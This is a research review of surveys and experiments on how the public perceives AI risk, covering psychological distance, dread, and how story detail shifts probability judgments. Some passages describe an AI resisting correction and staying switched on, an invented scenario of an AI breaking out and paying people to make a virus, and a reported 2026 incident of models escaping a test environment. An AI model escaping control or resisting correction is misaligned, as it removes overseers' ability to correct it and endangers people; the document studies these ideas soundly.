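The Swedish survey shows how easily "unlikely" can be mistaken for "impossible". Two-thirds of respondents said that AI would not lead to uncontrollable superintelligence, but they could only choose between "will" and "will not". Someone who put the chance at 20% would reasonably have chosen "will not", so the table's "never" doesn't mean that two-thirds thought it impossible.

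People may also express disbelief by giving a distant date. The students in Budapest who put the worst futures from films 100 to 200 years away may have meant that they didn't really expect them. In that case, their doubt would have led them to choose a distant date, and suggesting an earlier one would only make them doubt these futures more.

### Writing oneself into a distant disaster

A better test is to make a risk feel closer and see what else changes. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two University of Michigan experiments that did this. Neither was about the risks of AI, although AI helped to tell the stories.

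Each participant first answered questions about their own life. The As-If Machine used the answers to write the opening of a story in which something had gone wrong, and the participant then continued it for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore. In the story used in the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to government training grants. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day.

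The researchers randomly assigned some people to read a story on the same topic written by experts, and others to write with the system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about policy and about how close the risk felt, such as whether they could clearly imagine the cuts affecting them. The table gives the As-If Machine's advantage over each alternative in standard deviations.

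| Outcome, and what the As-If Machine is compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose substantially only for satellites. That support included intentions to vote against politicians who would cut satellite security funding. Making a risk feel closer therefore doesn't reliably change what people want done about it.

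Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's politics predicted their views on it better. The As-If Machine raised support for science funding, compared with reading the story, by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and by almost nothing among the rest.

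That explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured policy support for satellites with seven questions but support for science funding with only two, one of them about how much American science had benefited the respondent over the past decade. Imagining a wait for a doctor gives people little reason to change their answer to that question.

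Many participants in the satellite experiment said they hadn't realised how much of daily life depends on satellites, including paying by card. Learning this could have changed their views on policy even if the risk had felt no closer.

If the explanation is right, the effect of making an AI catastrophe feel closer would depend on how settled opinion about AI is. In 2023, that opinion probably resembled opinion about satellites, since the topic was new to most people and liberals and conservatives were about equally worried. By September 2026, AI was constantly in the news and liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives, which makes opinion about AI look more like opinion about science funding. People who seldom follow the news might still be easier to persuade.

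Vivid detail can also make a disaster harder to believe. In the satellite experiment, participants most often complained that the story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story in which AI kills the participant's family would probably get more of these complaints, and the absurdity heuristic could undo some of the effect of making the risk feel close. Some participants in the science experiment also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they thought less about policy.

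The participants came from Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues found that people on Prolific see less risk in AI than a nationally representative sample does, even after adjusting for demographic differences. The study measured everything right after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

### Concern or action?

Psychological distance doesn't explain much about how concerned people are. Many Americans expect superintelligence soon and see plenty of danger for people in their own country. They see less danger for themselves, but the surveys that show this weren't about extinction. Concern about AI ending humanity also isn't especially weak.

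Psychological distance may partly explain why people do so little. The 27% of voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction from AI likely may have had different timescales in mind. In YouGov's 2023 poll, about a third of the people who expected humanity to end within a thousand years expected it within ten (18 ÷ 51). If the same proportion applied to Jain's 27%, only about 9% or 10% of all voters thought AI likely to end humanity within a decade, close to the 9% that Rethink Priorities found in 2023. The rest of the 27% might have had a fairly sensible reason to put food prices first, at least if they thought there would be time to deal with AI later.

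This estimate is rough, because YouGov asked about every cause of extinction, and did so three years earlier. Even so, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. If all of them expected extinction within a decade, roughly four in five of the voters who expected this still did not rank AI in their top two, even though the danger they expected was near and would affect them too.

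## Loss of control compared with concrete harms

Even a close and personal danger can be hard to worry about if people can't picture it. If abstractness keeps concern down, we would expect people to worry less about loss of control than about harms with an obvious victim, and we would expect a concrete story about losing control to narrow the gap.

### Why loss of control is hard to picture

The phrase "loss of control" does not specify a victim, a place, or what the systems do once nobody can stop them, so someone can understand it without picturing a scene. But people who hear about a cloned voice asking a grandmother for bail money can picture the phone and the bank, and can ask whether their own grandmother would pay.

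Losing a job to AI is just as easy to picture, but there is no agreed story of how people would lose control of it. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* sets out a common version, in which people fail to specify what they really want, the AI adopts sub-goals such as staying switched on, it improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and it resists their attempts to correct it. These steps are tendencies rather than events, so anyone turning them into a story has to choose whether the AI robs banks, deceives a general or orders a pathogen, and a listener can find fault with any of these choices. Experts also disagree about whether loss of control will happen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that some thought it likely within several years and others thought that implausible.

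Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to one's own life. They illustrate it with Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, apart from a peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. They rose again, by less, in August 2025, when searches about AI and suicide rose much more after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose too. Searches measure curiosity more than worry, but the timing suggests that Raine's death led people to look for rules, which warnings about extinction had not done.

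Trippenbach and colleagues offer two more explanations: reminders of death make people defensive, and people underestimate exponential growth. They acknowledge that nobody has tested any of the three explanations directly on warnings about AI. Nuclear war would also kill the listener, yet it was one of the two causes of extinction that worried Americans most, which counts against the explanation about death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, moved the public because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But nuclear war has both a precedent and familiar images, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more.

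### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi, reports the largest experiments to compare the two kinds of risk. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

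Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment included all three measures.

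In that third experiment, people rated existential risks clearly lower than immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three experiments.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
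|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.31* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
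| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Five alarming headlines therefore raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6% of its four-point range. On the ten-point version, the rise was about 3% of the range. People didn't dismiss the headlines, but their views changed only slightly.

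### Does worry about extinction distract from other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing. The 2023 editorial in *Nature* and several AI researchers have made this claim. If the hypothesis were true of ordinary readers, the headlines about extinction should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms.

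The only sign of this was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the adjustment. The third and largest experiment found a small rise. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15, or less than 2% of the scale, so any distraction caused by the headlines was small.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this was the obvious result to expect, since learning a new reason to fear something seldom makes the old reasons less frightening. It quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the study appeared. One commenter pointed out that the finding applies in only one direction, so worry about bias or job losses could still crowd out worry about extinction.

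Distraction could also happen among the people who set agendas and hand out money, and headline experiments can't test for that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Narayanan doubts that there has been much distraction at that level either, because campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* also found little support for the distraction hypothesis. It noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. One of the philosophers who wrote it works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

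In the experiments, worrying about one AI risk doesn't seem to leave people less worried about others, as the "finite pool of worry" would predict. Worry about rent and health care may still reduce worry about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi's published results don't cover that.

### Why extinction and bias had the same impact score

Surprisingly, people gave existential risks about the same impact score as risks such as biased decisions. There are less alarming explanations than the literal reading, which is that the public sees the end of humanity as no worse than unfair hiring software.

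The rating scale stops at 10, so someone who gives biased hiring an 8 can give extinction only two points more, even if she thinks it a billion times worse. Some people also can't or won't imagine something they find ridiculous, even when the question says "if it were to occur". Suppose 20% of respondents gave extinction a 1 for this reason and everybody else gave it a 9. Its average would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.4, the same as the average for biased hiring if everyone gave that a 7.4. Equal averages could therefore come from a public that sees no difference between the two harms, or from one in which most people see a large difference and a minority can't or won't imagine extinction.

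A survey with a different scale found that voters and experts both rated existential scenarios as much less likely than economic and ethical ones, but much greater in impact. In October 2023 Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 scenarios, from the loss of privacy to human extinction. Respondents gave the likelihood of each within a decade or two as a percentage and rated its impact on a slider labelled negligible, minor, moderate, major and catastrophic.

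The slider's labels may explain why this survey's results differ from Hoes and Gilardi's. People know where to put extinction on a scale that ends at "catastrophic", but a 10 for "significant" could mean many things. Rating 18 scenarios also gave people more to compare extinction with. Neither team tested these explanations, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues' result fits common sense better, and it suggests that people rank extinction low because they think it unlikely rather than because they don't see how bad it would be.

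Voters also rated the existential scenarios as more likely than the experts did. But weighting the voters' answers to match the electorate reduced the effective sample size to about 140, and the experts were the 1.5% who agreed to take part when the researchers emailed 8,000 people. The comparison between scenarios is more reliable than the comparison between voters and experts, because the same people judged all 18 scenarios.

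In the University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The experiments mainly measured capability, likelihood and impact, not worry, and the difference between likelihood and worry affects how to read the press release.

### Which warnings make people want to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans more directly which messages about AI would move them to act. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Each person therefore saw each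 message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18).

Messages about jobs scored highest and messages about children also did well, whatever the wording. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The result for mental health depended heavily on one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the average for its whole theme.

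The study's four authors work in campaigning and policy, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue for building public demand for regulation around everyday harms. This gave them a stake in the result, but not an obvious one, because they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and that kind of message came last.

The method only compares messages with one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would make people more willing to act. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and few people who say they would write to a politician go on to do it. Going by this test, a campaigner who can use only one message should probably choose jobs or children, but the test does not show that warnings about extinction put people off.

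Trippenbach and colleagues hope that safety testing, independent audits, legal liability and other rules prompted by everyday harms would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that the effort could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Another objection, from the comments on the post about distraction, is that people who think the real problem is racist or job-destroying AI may be content for companies to build ever more powerful systems once those companies have fixed that problem.

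### Is abstractness really the reason?

The ordering is the same in polls. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in February and March 2026, 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

But this isn't a fair test of abstractness. The questions were about technology in general rather than AI, and they compared a possible event with effects that people already see. People can be certain that misinformation exists and worry accordingly, even though it isn't especially concrete. In the same survey, 74% were concerned about political polarisation, which has no more of a victim, place or weapon than loss of control does. People worry about it because they have lived with it. Familiarity may therefore matter more than concreteness. If so, a vivid story about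 an AI takeover would help less than its tellers hope.

A September 2026 question from the Quinnipiac University Poll comes closer to a fair test, because both options concerned "harm to humanity". Asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose AI that people use to do harm, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and the rest gave no opinion. An AI agent's motives are harder to imagine than those of a person who does harm.

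Still, a third of the public chose loss of control, and those who didn't may have had good reasons. Criminals and hostile governments already exist, and someone who thinks machines only do what people tell them will naturally fear the people. In the same poll, nearly three-quarters were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so many of the 52% who chose misuse by people must also take the danger from AI itself seriously.

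### How detail changes a probability

Concrete stories can change how likely a catastrophe seems and how much people care about it. Psychologists have studied two ways this happens, which are easy to confuse because both involve adding detail.

The first is unpacking, which means listing the ways something could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so a longer list usually makes the same event seem more likely. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995) by describing a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. They asked half of the doctors for the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Doctors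 with the shorter list gave "none of the above" 50%. Doctors with the longer list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%.

In another test, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack. He could die in hospital, die within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer. These cover every possibility, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%. They added up to 164%, because each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about.

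A bare question about AI should therefore produce lower estimates than one that lists the routes to disaster. The extinction question was the barest of the 18 in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey. Respondents estimated the likelihood that AI "leads to human extinction", with no further detail, whereas the question about the collapse of civilisation described AI running the food supply until people lost control of it and starved. The wording may explain some of extinction's low rating.

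The second way is conjunction, in which a story joins several events with "and". Unpacking an event doesn't change its true probability, but each event added with "and" lowers the story's probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged. The story and numbers below are made up.

| Step in the story | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI pursues a goal that its makers didn't intend | 50% | 50% |
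| It breaks out of the company's computers | 20% | 10% |
| It pays people to make a virus | 10% | 1% |
| The virus kills more than a tenth of humanity | 5% | 0.05% |

The whole story has a chance of one in 2,000, but it may feel far more likely because each step explains the next. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007) defines the absurdity of a claim as the negative logarithm of its probability. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding absurdities, so a story should seem more absurd with every step. Yudkowsky suggested that people average the absurdities instead. Averaging the four above corresponds to a probability of about 15% (the fourth root of 0.0005), which is 300 times too high.

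Yet the story's low probability is weak evidence about the general risk. If there were 100 such stories, each as likely as this one, and no two could both happen, the chance that one of them would happen would be 5%. Many people make the opposite mistake of judging the general risk by one unlikely story. The blogger who wrote about distraction complains that sceptics pick the scenario they find least plausible, explain why it is silly and conclude that building machines more capable than people is safe.

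*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that describing an event in more detail often makes it feel less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. A longer description is harder to take in, and people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Since most people can already picture a robot uprising, a detailed account might make one seem less likely to them.

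Listing the separate probabilities of an event's causes can make the event seem less likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read that about 8% would catch it from one kind of flea, 10% from another, and so on through seven kinds. On average, these people thought infection was less likely, although the total was still 58%. Most answered sensibly, but a small group gave very low answers, in some cases because they had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. Similarly, if an expert says that AI could cause a catastrophe in five separate ways, each with a 1% chance, some listeners will probably conclude that the total risk is 1%.

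### Do takeover stories correct neglect or create a new error?

A story can mislead people, but it can also tell them something they didn't know. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made this point about two groups of forecasters. The first group rated a Soviet invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break as more likely than the second group rated a break alone. Perhaps nobody in the second group had thought of Poland. If so, the story gave the first group a plausible cause, and they were right to raise their estimate of a break.

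Suppose a woman can't think of any way for software to kill people and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. After hearing the virus story, she realises that an AI could hire people to do what it can't do itself, and she corrects her estimate to 2%. If she also gives the virus story a 15% chance, she has made a new error, and she may prepare for a virus when the danger is a war.

There is a little evidence that stories broaden people's thinking. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people what good and harm a health application might do. Those who first read short stories about such applications named a wider range of harms than those who didn't, and those who also discussed the stories with simulated experts named the widest range. The entropy of their answers across 17 types of harm rose from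 2.3 to 2.9 to 3.7, equivalent to an even spread over about five, eight and 13 types. The range of benefits widened in much the same way, so the stories did not just make people gloomier. The study was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and Zhao and colleagues did not ask how likely the harms were.

An experiment could test whether a concrete scenario raises people's estimates of AI risk because it informs them or because it is dramatic. One group would read a single sentence saying that an AI might pay people to make a virus, a second would read the same thing as a gripping story with names, dates and a laboratory, and a third would read neither. Everyone would then estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe. If the sentence raised estimates as much as the story did, people would be learning about a route they had overlooked. If only the story raised them, the cause would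 be its drama, since the names and dates are no reason to think a catastrophe more likely.

OpenAI's models really did escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face, so describing that incident in detail doesn't lower its probability, as it would for an invented scenario. A listener who knows about it has good reason to think the virus story more likely. If the incident convinced her that the first two steps were certain to happen, the chance of the whole story would rise tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%. The last two steps would still be as unlikely as before, which is easy to forget when a story runs smoothly from the real incident to the imaginary virus.

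## Dread and the unknown: rating AI against other hazards

People judge a danger by more than how many it might kill or how easily they can picture it. Many drivers accept a risk on the road that they would refuse from a nuclear power station, partly because they chose to drive and are in control of the car. The prediction that people will dread an AI catastrophe instead of dismissing it comes from the psychometric paradigm, a method psychologists began using in the 1970s to measure such differences.

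### From ratings to dimensions

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues set the pattern for later studies by asking people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities (described in Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*). Two concerned exposure: whether people take the risk voluntarily and how much control they have over it. Four concerned knowledge: how new the risk is, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, and whether the harm is immediate or delayed. The other three were whether the risk kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how severe the consequences are. Respondents in such studies also say how risky each item seems and how strictly they want the government to regulate it.

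The researchers then average the ratings for each hazard on each quality, such as newness or control, and check which qualities rise and fall together across the list. For instance, hazards that seem new also tend to be ones that people think scientists understand poorly. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain such correlations. Similarly, a teacher might notice that pupils who are good at fractions are also good at percentages, and attribute both to a general ability in arithmetic.

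Two dimensions, dread and the unknown, have come up repeatedly, along with a third for the number of people exposed. Dread is one of the nine qualities, but the dimension of the same name also covers control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. Course notes for Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, which follow Slovic, use X-rays as an example of low dread and nuclear power as an example of high dread. On the unknown dimension, bees are at the familiar end and genetically engineered food is at the unfamiliar end.

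A small example with invented numbers shows how the dimensions emerge. Suppose people rate four hazards from 1 to 7 on four qualities, and their average ratings are as follows.

| Hazard | Hard to control | Can kill many at once | New | Poorly understood by scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A new food additive | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| A large dam | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

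Across the four hazards, "hard to control" and "can kill many at once" have a correlation of 0.92, as do "new" and "poorly understood". Correlations between qualities from different pairs are weak (0.19 or −0.19), so two dimensions can account for about 98% of the variation in the table. Averaging the first pair gives a dread score of 6.5 for the dam and AI, and 1.5 for cycling and the additive. Averaging the second pair gives an unknown score of 6.5 for AI and the additive, and 1.5 for the dam and cycling. On a chart of the two scores, each hazard would fall in a different corner. Real studies use far more hazards, because four could easily show this pattern by chance.

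### Nuclear power and the meaning of an accident

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, charted 81 hazards in this way. Nuclear power was in the corner where both dread and the unknown are high. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 original activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard causes annually, whereas the public's followed dread.

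Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier it seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. The unknown dimension mattered much less for these judgments. In the invented example, people would therefore see the dam and AI as the riskiest of the four, even though bicycles kill people every year and large dams rarely fail.

The paradigm also predicts strong reactions to small accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet Slovic wrote that no other accident in American history had been so costly for society. A train crash can kill many people without changing what people think of trains, because they know roughly how trains fail. But an accident in a poorly understood system may look like a warning of worse to come, so people respond to that warning as well as to the damage.

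In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed that news organisations, campaigners and officials reshape information about a risk as they pass it on, which can strengthen or weaken the public's response. Clahsen and colleagues give the example of genetically modified food. When worrying but unpublished research drew heavy media coverage, people saw more risk in the food and less benefit. The perceived risk fell as the coverage faded, but people still saw less benefit at least a year later.

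An accident can also make a hazard more familiar. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, happened to survey people shortly before the 1986 disaster and surveyed them again shortly after. They dreaded nuclear power more than before, but they also thought its risk was better known and rated its severity lower. One guess is that some had imagined an even worse accident. The sample was small and the study covered only the short term, but it suggests that a serious AI accident might make AI both more frightening and less mysterious. If dread affects worry more than unfamiliarity does, as in Slovic's work, worry would rise overall.

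The Hugging Face incident of 2026 killed nobody but still horrified many of the people in Engagious' focus groups, which fits the prediction about small accidents. The no-precedent discount would also predict that people change their minds after an incident, but because they finally have an example to remember. The two explanations make different predictions about accidents with the same death toll. If people treat an AI accident as a warning sign, a failure of a hospital's AI system that killed ten patients should alarm them far more than a failure of its oxygen supply that killed ten. If they only need a precedent, their reaction should depend on how closely the accident resembles the catastrophe, and an ordinary software fault should change few minds about machines escaping control.

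### Scales for the threat of AI

People seem to have clear reasons to place AI in the same corner as nuclear power. It is new, its developers can't fully explain how it works, and some of them say it could kill everybody. The evidence on where people do place it is fairly limited, because recent studies tend to ask about only some of the paradigm's nine qualities or don't include other hazards for comparison.

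Some researchers have built questionnaires specifically for AI. Liang and Lee's 2015 American survey asked people how afraid they were of four things: robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, AI, and people trusting AI to do work. About a quarter of Americans had heightened fear on this measure, and heavy viewers of science fiction were moderately more afraid. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, objected that the four items mix different things. A factory worker who fears for his job and a reader of science fiction who fears a robot uprising could get the same score.

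Kieslich and colleagues' scale separates four things an AI system might do: recognise patterns, predict, recommend, and decide. They tested it on 891 Germans, asking about AI in lending, hiring and medicine. People found AI more threatening the more it could do by itself. An AI that identified an illness or suggested a treatment worried them little, but they were warier of one that chose the treatment on its own. This fits the dread dimension, which includes lack of control. People also felt less threatened by AI in medicine than by AI that screens applicants for jobs or loans. A single dread score for "AI" would hide these differences.

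*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) did similar work for robots. Its 12 questions cover people's emotional state, how physically vulnerable they feel, how ominous the robot seems and how mentally prepared they are to deal with it. The scale predicted people's reactions better than an older questionnaire on perceived safety did. But it measures the perceived danger of a robot encountered in person, and someone could feel safe beside a robot vacuum cleaner while worrying about what an AI system in a data centre might do.

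### Seventy-one futures in Germany

The largest set of ratings comes from RWTH Aachen University. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI will do in the next ten years, from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. Each person rated a random 15 statements, so about 230 people rated each one. They rated how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as the midpoint.

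The ratings were mostly negative, with an average risk of +35 and an average overall judgment of −20. Only 16 of the 71 statements got a positive overall judgment. When asked what the main aim of AI governance should be, 45% chose human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency. The paradigm would predict this for a dreaded technology, although many people might want a human in charge of any machine.

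Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, later asked 119 academic AI experts to rate the same statements. The table gives both groups' average ratings for the statements closest to AI catastrophe, with two everyday worries for comparison.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Personal risk, public | Personal risk, experts |
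|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | +56 | +61 | +67 | +65 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 | +49 | +46 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 | +49 | +16 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 | +39 | +23 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +13 | +25 | +35 | +19 |

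The German public thought loss of control over AI somewhat more likely than not within ten years, and gave it the eighth-highest risk rating of the 71 statements. Even "destroys humanity" averaged −20 for likelihood, or about 3 on the original scale from 1 to 6. If most people had dismissed the idea, the average would have been much closer to 1.

Dread alone can't explain the risk rating for AI destroying humanity. It came 28th, well below AI judging court cases (+65) and level with AI deciding who gets an important loan (+42). If dread determined the ratings, it should have come at or near the top, since nothing has more catastrophic potential. Anyone who imagined AI destroying humanity should also have rated it the greatest possible risk to themselves. People may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely or refused to take the statement seriously.

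### Likelihood and risk

Across the 71 statements, a development's average likelihood rating was nearly unrelated to its average risk rating. The correlation was 0.15, so differences in likelihood accounted for only about 2% of the variation in risk. With just 71 statements, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Engineers often define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the weak correlation may look like proof that the public ignores probability.

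The lack of a link between likelihood and perceived risk across the statements doesn't prove that people ignored likelihood. A 6% chance of losing $1,000 and a 60% chance of losing $100 both mean an average loss of $60, so a list with many such pairs would show no link even if everybody multiplied likelihood by loss correctly. Some people may also have rated how bad each development would be if it happened, in which case its likelihood would be irrelevant. When Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements, those who expected more of the developments to happen also tended to see more risk in them, though the correlation was only 0.21.

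The finding supports a more modest claim, that people can find something risky without expecting it. Respondents rated AI making political decisions at −17 for likelihood and +63 for risk. Nuclear war is the usual example outside AI, and Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, cite it as a hazard that people dread intensely but consider fairly improbable.

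### Experts and Chinese respondents

On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit in the statements than the public did, but thought the developments more likely. The two groups differed most on catastrophe, with the public rating the destruction of humanity 56 points more likely than the experts did and loss of control 42 points more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had also found that US voters rated existential scenarios as more likely than experts did.

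The experts also gave risk less weight than the public did. In Brauner and colleagues' statistical model, perceived benefits influenced the public's overall judgment of AI about twice as much as perceived risks did, and the experts' judgment about three times as much. Slovic's nuclear experts also ranked hazards differently from the public, but they could draw on death counts, which don't exist for AI takeovers. The AI experts may be less frightened because they know more, because they have got used to the technology, or because people who fear AI seldom choose to build it.

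The expert sample is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Brauner and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and by emailing researchers, and 77 of the 119 were in Germany. Only about 25 experts rated each statement. Even so, the gaps on extinction and loss of control are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany. On average, the Chinese participants rated the AI developments as less risky (+4, against +18 for the Germans) and more beneficial (+22 against +7), but the two groups didn't differ clearly in how likely they thought the developments were. The Germans rated the risk of AI escaping human control at +70, and the Chinese participants rated it at +7.

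Those two figures rest on roughly a dozen people each, since everyone again rated only 15 statements. Relying on them is risky. The German group's risk rating for AI increasing social justice was +83, one of the highest on the list, while the 1,100 Germans in the larger survey gave the same statement +28. The participants were also mostly young, highly educated friends and acquaintances of the researchers. The overall difference between the countries is more trustworthy, because it averages over all the statements and fits earlier research that found more acceptance of AI in China. If that difference holds for the general population, a technology's position on the chart depends partly on who is rating it, and perhaps on how far they trust their government to manage it.

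### Sixteen worries or one?

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Travis M.'s *Study Report* shows that misinformation worried people most, followed by scams and authoritarian control. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh and superintelligence 13th, behind plagiarism and people passing off AI's work as their own. AI suffering came last by a wide margin.

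People were less concerned about superintelligence than about students cheating on their homework, which is not what we would expect if dread drove concern. Clearer Thinking defined superintelligence as an AI that far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, possibly in harmful ways, which sounds both uncontrollable and catastrophic. The order in the middle of the list is uncertain because the scores were close, but superintelligence was clearly below the top three. On average, people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about it.

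Half of the participants read a longer description of each problem, with examples. The one for superintelligence mentioned a billion cooperating AIs and the end of all life on earth. The added detail raised concern across the 16 problems by only 0.14 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

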